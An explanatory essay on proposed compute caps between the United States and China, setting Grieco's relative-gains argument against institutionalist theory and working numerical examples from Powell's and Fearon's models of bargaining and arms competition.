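# Relative-Gains Concerns and Unequal AI Compute Caps Between the United States and China

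## What a compute cap is and where the United States and China stand

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the hardware that states and companies use to build and run artificial intelligence, or on the amount of calculation they do with it. "Compute" can mean either the AI chips that a country or firm controls, along with the data centres and power to run them, or the calculation that the chips perform. Several research groups have proposed a cap between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, to slow development until people know how to control the systems they are building.

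The United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China, so negotiators of any cap would have to decide what happens to that lead. A freeze would keep China far behind, while an equal limit would require the United States to give up an advantage it has spent heavily to gain. Either way, one government could refuse a cap that would make it better off, because the cap would leave the other side relatively stronger. Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1980s how often states behave this way. Neorealists think states must guard their power relative to others because no common government stands above them, so they expect such refusals often. Liberal institutionalists expect them less, because they think rules, monitoring and repeated dealings let self-interested states cooperate anyway.

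### Counting compute

An AI system needs algorithms, data, skilled people and compute. Of these, compute is the easiest to count. Anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds and carry it across a border unseen, whereas an advanced chip is a physical object that only a handful of factories can make. Large numbers of chips also need a conspicuous building and a lot of electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a data centre at Abilene, Texas, that received its first chips in June 2025. By December it was running an estimated 100,000, with more than 200 megawatts of capacity. Satellites can photograph a site of that size during construction.

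Counting chips is a misleading way to measure compute because chips differ in speed. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) defines a country's total compute as its stock of AI processors, with each processor weighted by its effectiveness. The weights are open to dispute because they depend on how effectiveness is measured. By the paper's figures, the H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, has about 32% more processing power than the Huawei 910C, then China's best chip, and 50% more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch stored numbers). A hundred H200s therefore equal about 132 Huawei 910Cs by processing power and 150 by memory bandwidth. Training a model tends to depend on processing power, while answering users' requests often depends on memory bandwidth.

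### Four things a cap can limit

A cap can apply to single training runs, the long calculations in which a developer produces a model. The size of a run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. This kind of limit targets the activity that worries people without restricting ordinary use, but it is hard to verify because an inspector has to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

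Limits on cluster size (how many chips a developer may link together in one place) are easier to check, because inspectors can see a large cluster from outside and count its chips on a visit. But developers can get around these limits by spreading a training run over several smaller sites, which slows the run somewhat.

A limit on chip stocks covers every chip a country holds, so it restricts running finished models as well as training new ones. This matters because a state with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model. The difficulty is the initial inventory, because each side must believe the other's declaration of what it holds, including any chips the other has smuggled in or placed abroad.

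Limits on chip production apply to a few factories that are hard to hide, but they work slowly because chips last for several years. American export controls have already had this delay. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that had entered China before the United States updated its controls in 2023. A production limit would also leave existing chips in use, so negotiators would probably have to pair it with a limit on chip stocks.

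### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain from an agreement is how much better off it is with the agreement than without it. Its relative gain is how much the agreement changes its position against its rival. Suppose each government could score its overall prospects. Without a cap, the United States scores 60 and China 40; with a cap, they score 80 and 50. Both gain absolutely, by 20 and 10 points, but the gap between them grows from 20 points to 30, so China loses 10 points relative to the United States. A Chinese government would sign if it looked only at its own score, but would refuse if it gave enough weight to the gap.

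With compute it is easy to pick the wrong baseline. The tempting comparison is between the capped ratio and equality, or between the capped ratio and today's, when the one that counts is with the no-deal path, the course a state expects the ratio to take if there is no agreement. In this invented case the ratio is heading from 10:1 to 20:1:

| | United States | China | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
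| Today | 100 | 10 | 10:1 |
| Later, no agreement | 400 | 20 | 20:1 |
| Later, capped at today's level | 100 | 10 | 10:1 |

Under the cap, China has a tenth of American compute and half the chips it would have had without a deal. This is still a relative gain for China, because without the cap it would have had only a twentieth of American compute. The United States loses in relative terms but stays far ahead. If the no-deal row were 400 against 80, a ratio of 5:1, the same cap would be a relative loss for China. Whether a freeze at 10:1 favours Washington or Beijing therefore depends on the ratio expected without a deal, which forecasters disagree about.

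The effect of a cap also depends on whether the American lead is measured as a ratio or a difference. If the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and both would have grown tenfold without a deal, a freeze at today's levels keeps the ratio at 10 to 1. A planner who thinks in ratios would see no relative change. But the freeze also leaves the United States ahead by 90 units instead of 900, which a planner who thinks in surplus chips would see as a large American loss.

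The largest absolute gain either state could get from holding less compute than it can afford is a lower risk of losing control of AI. If a developer in either country built a system that nobody could correct or shut down, the harm would spread beyond that country. A cap that slowed the fastest developers would give safety research time to catch up. Governments that disagree about how likely such a loss of control is will value the same cap differently.

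Monitored limits would also lead to fewer crises. A government that suspects its rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to disarm, coerce or dominate everyone else, has a motive to threaten or sabotage that rival first. Monitoring would let each side judge the other's progress from evidence instead of suspicion.

Savings look like the weakest of the three. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put spending on compute clusters by the biggest American technology companies at some $670 billion in 2026, about 2% of the country's output, but most of this is commercial investment. They calculate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month once it runs at full capacity. A cap would save whatever the two countries spend just to keep up with each other, but it would also forgo that income.

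Relative gains are already an explicit concern in the American debate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the democracies need "a shift in relative progress" that keeps the centre of gravity in the democratic world, rather than an overall acceleration in building data centres.

### How much compute each country has

In April 2026 Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9:1 and 12:1, based on national stocks of AI chips weighted by effectiveness. *The Compute Coalition* measures compute by location, and reports that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI clusters and whose data the Carnegie study draws on, put China's share at about 15% in May 2025. The American and Chinese shares make a ratio of only 5:1.

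Much of the gap between the 5:1 and 10:1 estimates may come from what the analysts counted and when. Epoch counted only the large clusters it could identify, while a national stock also includes chips at smaller sites. The estimates are also a year apart, and the United States built very quickly in that time. Counting by location leaves out compute that each country's companies own or rent abroad, such as an American company's data centre in the Gulf or the foreign machines that Chinese developers rent. Counting by owner gives a different result again, with Google alone holding roughly a quarter of global AI computing power across all locations. The most important measure for a cap is who controls the compute, which is also the hardest to observe from outside.

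The range of 9:1 to 12:1 is itself uncertain because analysts have to estimate the chips already installed in China, the output of Chinese factories, legal imports, smuggling and how long chips last. Public estimates of factory output alone differ fourfold for 2025. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If all of these were 910Cs, the two estimates would equal about 150,000 and 600,000 H200s in processing power.

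Errors in the Chinese total also move the ratio more. If the count is 100 units for the United States and 10 for China, one overlooked unit in China means the true ratio is about 9:1, while one overlooked unit in the United States means it is 10.1:1. China's total therefore needs the closer count, even though China is the less transparent of the two countries.

Sales of American chips could have shifted the ratio since April. A rule of January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that this could mean as many as 2 million chips, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that. Purchases seem to have fallen well short. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi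 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had a policy to defend, but if he is right, the sales most likely to narrow the American lead have stayed small. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A ratio near 10:1 is still a reasonable working figure, though the Chinese side of it is quite uncertain.

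### Two proposals for a cap

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, gather all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored facilities, and prohibit some kinds of AI research. The ceiling on training is low enough that the ten thousand H100s described above would reach it in about three days. Sixteen H100s, roughly the largest cluster that could stay outside monitoring, would need about five years, so the limit on clusters would do much to enforce the limit on training.

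The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario of a race to superintelligence, published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. Like the Institute's draft, the plan relies on an agreement between Washington and Beijing that restrains compute, and it has to divide compute between them. These are the two most detailed proposals now available.

### The state of US–China talks

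The two governments are talking about AI, but there is no public sign that they are negotiating a compute cap. Their officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, during a round in the United States. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed the dialogue in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. President Donald Trump played down expectations before the visit, writing of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and adding that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

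The visit produced two agreements. The governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither agreement affects either country's stock of chips. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, immediately said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

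The next exchange was due by November. Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would continue the dialogue. It was to include the incident channel and the sharing of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The programme contained no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted.

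Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later, Bessent announced the most specific result, which was that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Bessent also insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". It may have been possible partly because a rule about who orders an attack does not require either side to give up any chips.

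The United States still sets compute policy unilaterally. From 2022, the Biden administration sought the largest possible lead over China. The current debate is about what ratio of American to Chinese compute to maintain. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest aiming for about 8:1 or 9:1, slightly below the current figure, so that American companies can sell more chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, would allow exports only while the ratio is at least 10:1. Either policy would cap the American chips that China can buy without limiting American compute, and China would have no say in setting the cap. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as the main unresolved issue.

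## The relative-gains argument and the institutionalist reply

The neorealist argument comes from Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist who founded the school with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz began with the lack of a common government above states, which this literature calls anarchy. In this condition, an insecure state considering a deal must ask "Who will gain more?" as well as whether both sides will gain. If the gain divides two to one, the side with the larger share may later use it to damage or destroy the other. Uncertainty about what the other side will want in ten years is enough to raise this concern, even if neither side is hostile when they negotiate.

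Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this passage against the liberal institutionalists, who had treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. Grieco agreed that states worry about cheating, but argued that they would also refuse some bargains that everyone was certain to keep, because a partner stood to gain more. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they try to stop others from gaining on them but need not want to get further ahead themselves. Washington could therefore refuse a cap that helped China more, even if it had no wish to dominate China, and more inspections would not remove that objection.

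### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote the argument as a utility function, a rule for scoring how good an outcome is for a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff and W is its partner's. The sensitivity coefficient k is the weight the state gives to the gap between them. A state with k = 0 would consider only its own payoff, but Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

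The formula becomes a test for accepting a deal if V and W stand for gains over the no-deal path, so that refusing scores zero. The state accepts when U is positive, which means

V > k(W − V).

If the partner gains more, W − V is positive, and dividing by it gives

k < V/(W − V).

If a cap is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, the American score is 4 − 2k. China's score is 6 + 2k because the gap is in its favour.

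| k (the same for both) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | −2 | 12 |

The United States is indifferent at k = 2 and refuses the cap when k is higher, although the cap would still leave it 4 points better off. China accepts at every value of k. If the payoffs were reversed, China would refuse instead.

Making the whole deal bigger does not help, because the threshold depends on the ratio between the two gains. A cap worth 400 and 600 fails at the same k as one worth 4 and 6. Waltz's two-to-one split fails once k passes 1. Adding a benefit that both sides share equally raises the threshold, because it makes the gap smaller relative to the gains. If a lower risk of losing control of AI were worth another 20 points to each country, the payoffs would be 24 and 26, and the United States would accept the cap at any k below 12. Even on neorealist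 terms, then, two governments that fear the same disaster about equally should be able to accept a fairly uneven cap.

The side that gains more can also compensate the other. Each point China hands over raises the American payoff by one and closes the gap by two. At k = 3, a transfer of only 0.3 points would make the United States accept. Grieco gives several examples of such side-payments. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to bring them into the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would support Norwegian industry. For a compute cap, the side-payment might be chips, access to finished models or a trade concession. Chips would be awkward because they would change the compute ratio the cap was meant to set.

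### What raises k

Grieco expected k to vary with the relationship. It would be lowest in what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a pluralistic security community, a group of separate states, such as the United States and Canada, that have real assurance they will not fight each other, and it would rise as relations came closer to war. He also expected a state's k to be higher if the issue concerned security rather than prosperity, if the state's own power had been declining, if it could easily turn gains into further strength in the same field, or if that strength carried over into other fields.

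Most of these conditions raise k for both countries. The United States and China are long-term rivals, though they still trade heavily and are not at war. Both governments treat AI as a matter of security, even though companies pay for most of the chips. Gains in compute also carry over into other fields unusually well, because more compute helps a country build better AI, which is useful in weapons, intelligence and industry.

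Decline is the only factor on the list that clearly distinguishes the two countries. China's economy has grown faster than the American economy for most of the past four decades, which should make Washington more anxious than Beijing. But the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and is quickly building more, which should have the opposite effect. Grieco gives no rule for choosing between these trends.

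The larger difficulty is that an analyst can use the list to determine which way k moves, but not whether American k is 0.5 or 5. The example cap succeeds at one of these values and fails at the other. Policy debates give a rough hint of the size of k. The analysts who would let the American lead slip to 8:1 or 9:1 so that companies can sell more chips are trading some relative position for income, so they cannot place unlimited weight on the gap. Congressman Moolenaar's condition of at least 10:1 leaves much less room for such a trade.

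### The case for cooperation under anarchy

Institutionalists also assume that states are self-interested and operate under anarchy. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that such states can still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again and can see what the other is doing. Their model was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

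Suppose that in every three-month round of a compute cap, each state scores 3 if both comply and 1 if both build freely. A state that builds secretly while the other complies scores 5, and the one it deceives scores 0. In a single round, both cheat. Now let the rounds continue, and suppose that either state will abandon the cap for good once it catches the other cheating. Let w be the value a state puts on a point in the next round compared with a point now. Complying is worth 3/(1 − w) in total. Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Complying is the better choice when

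w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

This assumes that inspectors catch a cheat after one round. If they need four rounds, the cheat collects 5 points four times before the punishment begins, and the condition becomes w⁴ ≥ 0.5, so w must be at least 0.84. Monitoring is therefore central to the institutionalist account, because it shortens the time a cheat goes unpunished and so gives even fairly impatient governments a reason to comply. The argument also requires a next round. A cheat who gained a decisive strategic advantage before anyone noticed would have no retaliation to fear.

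Concern for relative gains makes this harder even when the cap treats both sides equally. With k = 1, the score for successful cheating rises from 5 to 10, because the cheat also values its 5-point lead. The scores for joint compliance and joint building stay at 3 and 1, so with detection after one round, w must now be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. Grieco's concern and the institutionalists' concern therefore partly overlap, because a state that cares about gaps has more reason to cheat.

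A long time horizon also makes agreement harder to reach, because governments that expect to live with a compute ratio for twenty years have good reason to hold out for a better one before they sign.

### Keohane's later reply

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane confined the relative-gains problem to "positional goods" such as status, which one state can gain only if another loses. He gave relative gains more room in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), written with Martin in reply to John Mearsheimer, a neorealist who had argued that institutions have minimal influence on what states do. Keohane and Martin thought it pointless to ask whether relative gains matter, and asked instead when they do. Their answer was that it depends on how many major states are involved and whether military technology favours attack or defence.

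Keohane and Martin relied on Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), in which relative-gains concerns are a serious problem between two states but weaken as more join. This is discouraging for a compute cap, because the United States and China together hold most of the world's compute and so are close to the two-state case. Keohane and Martin conceded that institutions would not matter if there were only two states with perfectly conflicting interests. But American and Chinese interests do not conflict perfectly as long as an uncontrollable AI would harm both countries.

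Keohane and Martin also rejected the idea that their theory applied only to economics. Neorealists hold that states must plan for the worst because they cannot know other states' capabilities or intentions. If so, reliable information should be especially valuable in security matters, since a state that knows more can stop planning for the worst. Institutions can also address unequal gains by showing each member what the others are getting and helping to even out the gains over time.

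They added a problem that early institutionalist work had underplayed. Two states may both prefer some agreement to none and still fail to reach one because each wants different terms. The United States might want a 12:1 cap and China a 3:1 cap, though both might prefer either cap to an unrestricted race. Inspectors cannot resolve this disagreement because it does not involve cheating. An institution can help by making one outcome the obvious place to settle, which game theorists call a focal point. The current ratio of chip stocks is a natural candidate for a compute cap, though China would have to accept a ratio that American export controls helped to create.

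### Does anarchy explain the fear?

Helen Milner (1991), in *The assumption of anarchy in international relations theory*, questioned the premise of anarchy that both schools shared. Scholars use "anarchy" in several senses, including disorder and the lack of a government, and can switch between them within an argument. Milner also doubted Waltz's sharp distinction between politics inside states, where authority is supposed to keep order, and politics between them. Some governments have little control at home, and some states follow common rules for decades. Milner proposed studying anarchy together with interdependence, or how each state's results depend on what others do.

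Grieco's own examples support this criticism. The United States shares no common government with either Canada or China, yet Grieco expected k to be far lower with Canada. If anarchy is the same in both cases and k differs, something else must explain most of the difference. Grieco could reply that anarchy keeps k above zero, but that matters little here, because the fate of a compute cap depends on whether k is above or below 2.

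Interdependence between the United States and China could raise or lower k. American companies design the leading AI chips, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. Each country can therefore punish the other without force for breaking a cap, which makes promises easier to believe. But dependence is also a weakness that a rival can exploit, and both governments have tried in recent years to reduce it.

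### Problems with the formula

In *Neo-institutional realism*, the Dutch political scientist Robert Lieshout (1992) accepted the realist premises but argued that Grieco's formula did not express them. He began with Grieco's verbal statement of the rule, that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if its partners gain more than it does. This rule does not account for what happens if the state refuses. A country facing certain destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. A state also will not join an arrangement that makes it worse off merely because its partner does even worse.

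This objection applies to compute. If both governments believed that an unrestricted race would probably end in an AI that nobody could control, refusing the cap would resemble refusing the alliance. Measuring V and W from the no-deal path, as above, resolves much of this problem, because avoiding that disaster then counts as part of the gain.

A problem remains with deals that would hurt both countries. Suppose the United States would lose 1 point and China would lose 4. At k = 1 the American score is −1 + 3 = 2, so the formula implies that the United States should agree to harm itself in order to harm China more, which a defensive positionalist would not do. This happens because the formula gives favourable and unfavourable gaps the same weight, k. Counting the gap only when the partner gains more would remove this result without changing the acceptance test.

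Lieshout also showed that k can make cooperation easier than Grieco's verbal rule allows. Suppose a state would gain 25 from a deal and its partner 60. The state refuses under the verbal rule, but with k = 0.7 its score is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. Under the formula, a state will also accept a one-point gap in its partner's favor unless k is very large. Lieshout concluded that the formula does not adequately describe what realists believe.

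That conclusion is too strong if the formula is taken as Grieco's real theory and the verbal rule as a loose summary. Any positive k still makes a state less willing to accept a deal in which its partner gains more than it would be if it looked only at its own gains. Lieshout did show that Grieco made two claims of different strength. The strong one, that states refuse whenever a partner gains more, would rule out nearly every compute cap, since no cap is likely to benefit both countries equally. The weaker one, that a partner's larger gain counts against a deal, allows many uneven caps and is much harder to disprove.

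Lieshout's replacement gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the state's own payoff and the remaining weight to the difference:

λV + (1 − λ)(V − W).

Lieshout's formula is Grieco's on a different scale, with probabilities and future rounds added. Without those additions, dividing Grieco's U by 1 + k gives Lieshout's expression, with λ = 1/(1 + k). A k of 2 corresponds to a λ of one third, and at those weights both formulas give the deal worth 25 and 60 a negative value.

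The main disagreement is over what determines how much weight states give to relative gains. Lieshout argued that states are most sensitive to gaps when they are close in power, because a small gain might then put one ahead. On this view, an extra data centre in China should trouble Washington less at a compute ratio of 10:1 than at 2:1, so the United States would find a freeze near today's ratio easier to accept than an equal cap. But Lieshout meant a state's total resources, and by that measure the two countries are much closer than they are in compute. The argument is also less convincing for the weaker side, because a state with a tenth of its rival's compute may avoid provoking that rival and still be very afraid of falling further behind.

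Lieshout expected successful institutions to make states less sensitive to relative gains over time, as states specialised and came to depend on the arrangement. A compute cap encourages such dependence less than a common market does, because a limit on chips gives neither country much reason to specialise.

### A taste for being ahead, or a fear of harm

Grieco argued that all states watch the gap in gains because they fear what others could do with a higher position. Grieco rejected some scholars' reading of realism, in which states seek the highest possible rank for its own sake. Grieco compared k to a coefficient in the mathematician Lewis Richardson's model of arms races that measures how strongly one state feels it must match the other's weapons.

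If k stands for fear, we should be able to split it into the harm feared and the chance of that harm. Suppose each point of gap in China's favour raises the chance of successful Chinese coercion by one percentage point, and that coercion would cost the United States 300 points. The expected harm is then 3 points for each point of gap, so k = 3 and the United States refuses the cap worth 4 to itself and 6 to China. If missile defences, stronger alliances or limits on military AI halved the increase in risk from each point of gap, k would fall to 1.5. The American score would then be 4 − 1.5 × 2 = 1, and the United States would accept the same cap.

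If a state wants to be ahead for its own sake, such safeguards would not help, and only a more equal division or a payment would. The two readings also differ over which gains matter. If China benefits more from a cap because it had been more exposed to AI accidents, a state that seeks status might still resent China's larger gain. A state that fears coercion has little reason to, because fewer accidents in China do not give Beijing a new way to coerce anyone.

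Later theorists mostly attributed relative-gains concerns to fear and tried to derive them instead of assuming them. In Robert Powell's model, states care only about their own payoffs but act as if they cared about relative gains when a rival could use its gains against them. In an exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called the model constructive but said it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

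*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) explains arms competition without assuming that states care about rank or are uncertain about each other's aims. In its model, states arm to deter attack. Arming makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for it, so attacking becomes more tempting and its rival has to arm more. States can agree to limit this competition, but only down to the level below which one of them would do better by going to war. If compute works like arms in this respect, there may be levels of compute that neither side can safely go below, however well each understands the other.

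Treating k as fear is closer to what Waltz and Grieco wrote, and more useful because it gives negotiators something to change besides the division of chips. It also makes k less of a fixed trait, since the same government could have a high k for a cap that left its rival able to attack and a low k for one that did not.

### A perfectly verified but unequal cap

Suppose that inspectors could find every chip in both countries and that neither government could cheat. The cap is again worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China. Early institutionalist theory predicts that both will sign, because both gain and the main obstacle has gone. Grieco's theory predicts that the United States will refuse if its k is above 2. In the other combinations of verification and gains, the two theories expect much the same:

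| Type of cap | Early institutionalists | Grieco |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains, well verified | Accept | Accept |
| Equal gains, poorly verified | Refuse or cheat | Refuse or cheat |
| Unequal gains, well verified | Accept | Refuse if k is high enough |
| Unequal gains, poorly verified | Refuse or cheat | Refuse or cheat |

The later institutionalist position is harder to distinguish from Grieco's. Keohane and Martin would expect two leading powers to bargain hard over an unequal cap, and would look to information to make the bargaining easier. Grieco's formula can be used to estimate how far information would help. Suppose the United States would gain 4 and, before inspections, fears that China might gain as much as 10. If it plans for that worst case, the gap is 6, and it accepts only if k is below 4/6, or about 0.67. If inspections then show that China would gain 6, the gap falls to 2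 and the limit on k rises to 2. An American government with a k of 1 would now accept the cap, while one with a k of 3 would still refuse. Information can also make agreement harder, because a government that had assumed equal gains would learn of the gap.

Even perfect inspection would not remove Waltz's original worry, because inspectors can count the chips China has today but cannot find out what a Chinese government will want in ten years. Neorealists therefore have good reason to doubt that verification alone would be enough. Institutionalists can reply that a working inspection system would at least give warning of a change in behaviour, and that the warning is more useful the more time there is to respond.

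Grieco suggested that institutionalists who wanted a demanding test should look at military dealings between East and West, where their theory was least likely to succeed. A compute cap between Washington and Beijing is a close modern equivalent. If the two signed a cap that plainly favoured one side, without any payment to the other, it would count heavily against the strong form of Grieco's claim. A refusal would be weaker evidence, because anyone can explain it afterwards by supposing that k was high. The changes that persuade a reluctant government to sign would be better evidence. If Washington dropped its objections once it got better inspection rights, with the division of chips unchanged, fear of cheating was probably the obstacle. If it already had all the inspections it wanted and agreed only after China gave up some chips, the obstacle was probably the gap in gains.

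## When a compute lead can be turned into military advantage

If governments care about relative gains because they fear their rivals, that fear should depend on whether a rival could turn its gains into military force. Powell's (1991) *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* models this idea with a small game. Most earlier writers had traced the dispute between neorealists and institutionalists to different assumptions about what states want. Powell kept states' preferences fixed and varied their circumstances, above all how much they would lose by fighting.

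### Powell's two-period game

The game has two states and two periods. Its subject is trade, but the reasoning applies to any bargain whose benefits a state can convert into military strength. The moves come in this order:

1. Both states choose their trade barriers for the first period at the same time.
2. Each state collects its economic gains, and whichever gained more is now also stronger.
3. In the second period, each state can trade again or attack.
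4. If either attacks, the stronger state has the better chance of winning. The winner takes the economic benefits of the period, but fighting has a cost.

Each state wants to maximize its own total over the two periods and gives no weight to the other's, so in Grieco's terms its k is zero.

To see how cooperation can still fail, suppose that trade in each period pays as follows (the numbers are invented):

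| Trade policies | Gains |
|---|---|
| Both open their markets | 3 each |
| One imposes a tariff, the other stays open | 4 for the tariff-setter, 1 for the other |
| Both impose tariffs | 2 each |
| Both close their markets | 0 each |

If neither state can use force, both impose tariffs in the last period because neither has later gains to protect. But each can keep the other's market open in the first period by threatening to close its own if the other cheats. A state that complies gets 3 + 2 = 5, while one that cheats gets 4 + 0 = 4, so both comply.

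Suppose now that either state can attack, that a state 3 points ahead is sure to win, that victory adds 6 points, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by c. A state that cheats in the first period ends it 3 points ahead, so it can attack instead of waiting to be punished and finish with 4 + 6 − c. That is more than the 5 it would get if both kept their markets open, whenever c is below 5. Neither state can then trust the other to keep its market open, so both impose tariffs throughout and get only 4 each. If c is above 1, no war follows, because two equally strong states would each get 3 − c on average from fighting and 2 from trading, but the possibility of attack still leaves each state a point worse off.

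A deal can open this gap even without cheating. Suppose inspectors rule out cheating, and a deal gives one state 5.5 and the other 2.5 in the first period. Both do better than the 2 each they would get under tariffs. But the favoured state is then 3 points ahead, and it will attack if 6 − c is more than the 2 it would get from trading, that is, if c is below 4. If so, the other state foresees the attack and refuses the deal, because it would end with at most 2.5 instead of the 4 it gets from two periods of tariffs. If c is 6, the other state accepts the same deal and gets 2.5 + 2 = 4.5.

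This state cares about its own total in both cases, though an observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that it disliked its partner's gains. Powell could therefore treat many of the differences between institutionalists and neorealists as special cases of one model, in which states behave as institutionalists expect when the losses from using force are too high to make it worthwhile, and as neorealists expect when those losses are low.

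*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, explains the change by comparing states to firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both want profit, and attribute the firms' different behaviour to the market. Powell treated states the same way. The post also criticizes the usual institutionalist model, the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the model no longer applies if one player can eliminate the other.

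The post argues, less convincingly, that all gains are relative because states have to divide anything worth fighting over. It cites the 1993 agreement between China and India, which confirmed a border that favoured China. A fixed stock of chips is similar, because a larger share for one country leaves less for the other. But China can benefit from a lower risk of losing control of AI without taking anything from the United States.

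### Arms that matter without a war

In Powell's model, states use their advantage by attacking. In Fearon's model, from *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack, and their arms also influence how they settle disputes in peacetime. A government could therefore refuse a compute cap because it expects to give way more often over trade, sea lanes or Taiwan, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

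In Fearon's model, states can agree to arm less, but only down to a floor. Low limits are fragile because a secret addition of a given size produces a larger relative lead. If each side has 100 units of compute and one secretly adds 50, it leads by 1.5:1. If each side has 10 units, the same addition gives it a lead of 6:1. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) extends Fearon's model to states that value the present more than the future. Such impatience could make limits easier or harder to keep, because an impatient government cares less about the years of military spending that a victory would save, but is also less afraid of starting a long arms race.

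The speed of change matters as well as the size of the lead. *In Memoriam* (Fearon, Lake and colleagues, 2022), a survey of Powell's work, describes a recurring theme in it, that a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war when neither side can commit not to exploit the shift later. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today the declining state has a 50% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to it. Next year its chance will be 20%. Its rival could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and would concede no more than 30. The declining state therefore does better by fighting now. A promise of 40 next year would not reassure it, because the rival would have no reason to keep the promise.

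If the declining state's chance fell only to 45%, the rival would concede up to 55, and a peaceful settlement could give the declining state more than 40. A cap that slowed a sudden shift in AI capability might therefore lower the risk of war even if it left the weaker side behind.

### A coercion test for a cap

These models suggest a simple test. A state should accept a cap if

A > Δp × L.

A is the state's absolute gain from the cap. Δp is the rise in the chance that its rival successfully coerces it, compared with the no-deal path, and L is what it would lose if that happened. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 100, the state would accept the deal only if the rise were no more than 5 percentage points. If fear is the only reason to care about relative gains, Δp × L equals the penalty k(W − V) in Grieco's formula.

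The result is very sensitive to L. If coercion meant the end of the state's independence and L were 1,000 instead of 100, a rise of half a percentage point in the risk of coercion would be enough for the state to refuse, and no intelligence agency can estimate such risks that finely. As in Grieco's formula, a bigger shared benefit makes the state more tolerant. With A at 25 and L back at 100, it could accept a rise of 25 percentage points.

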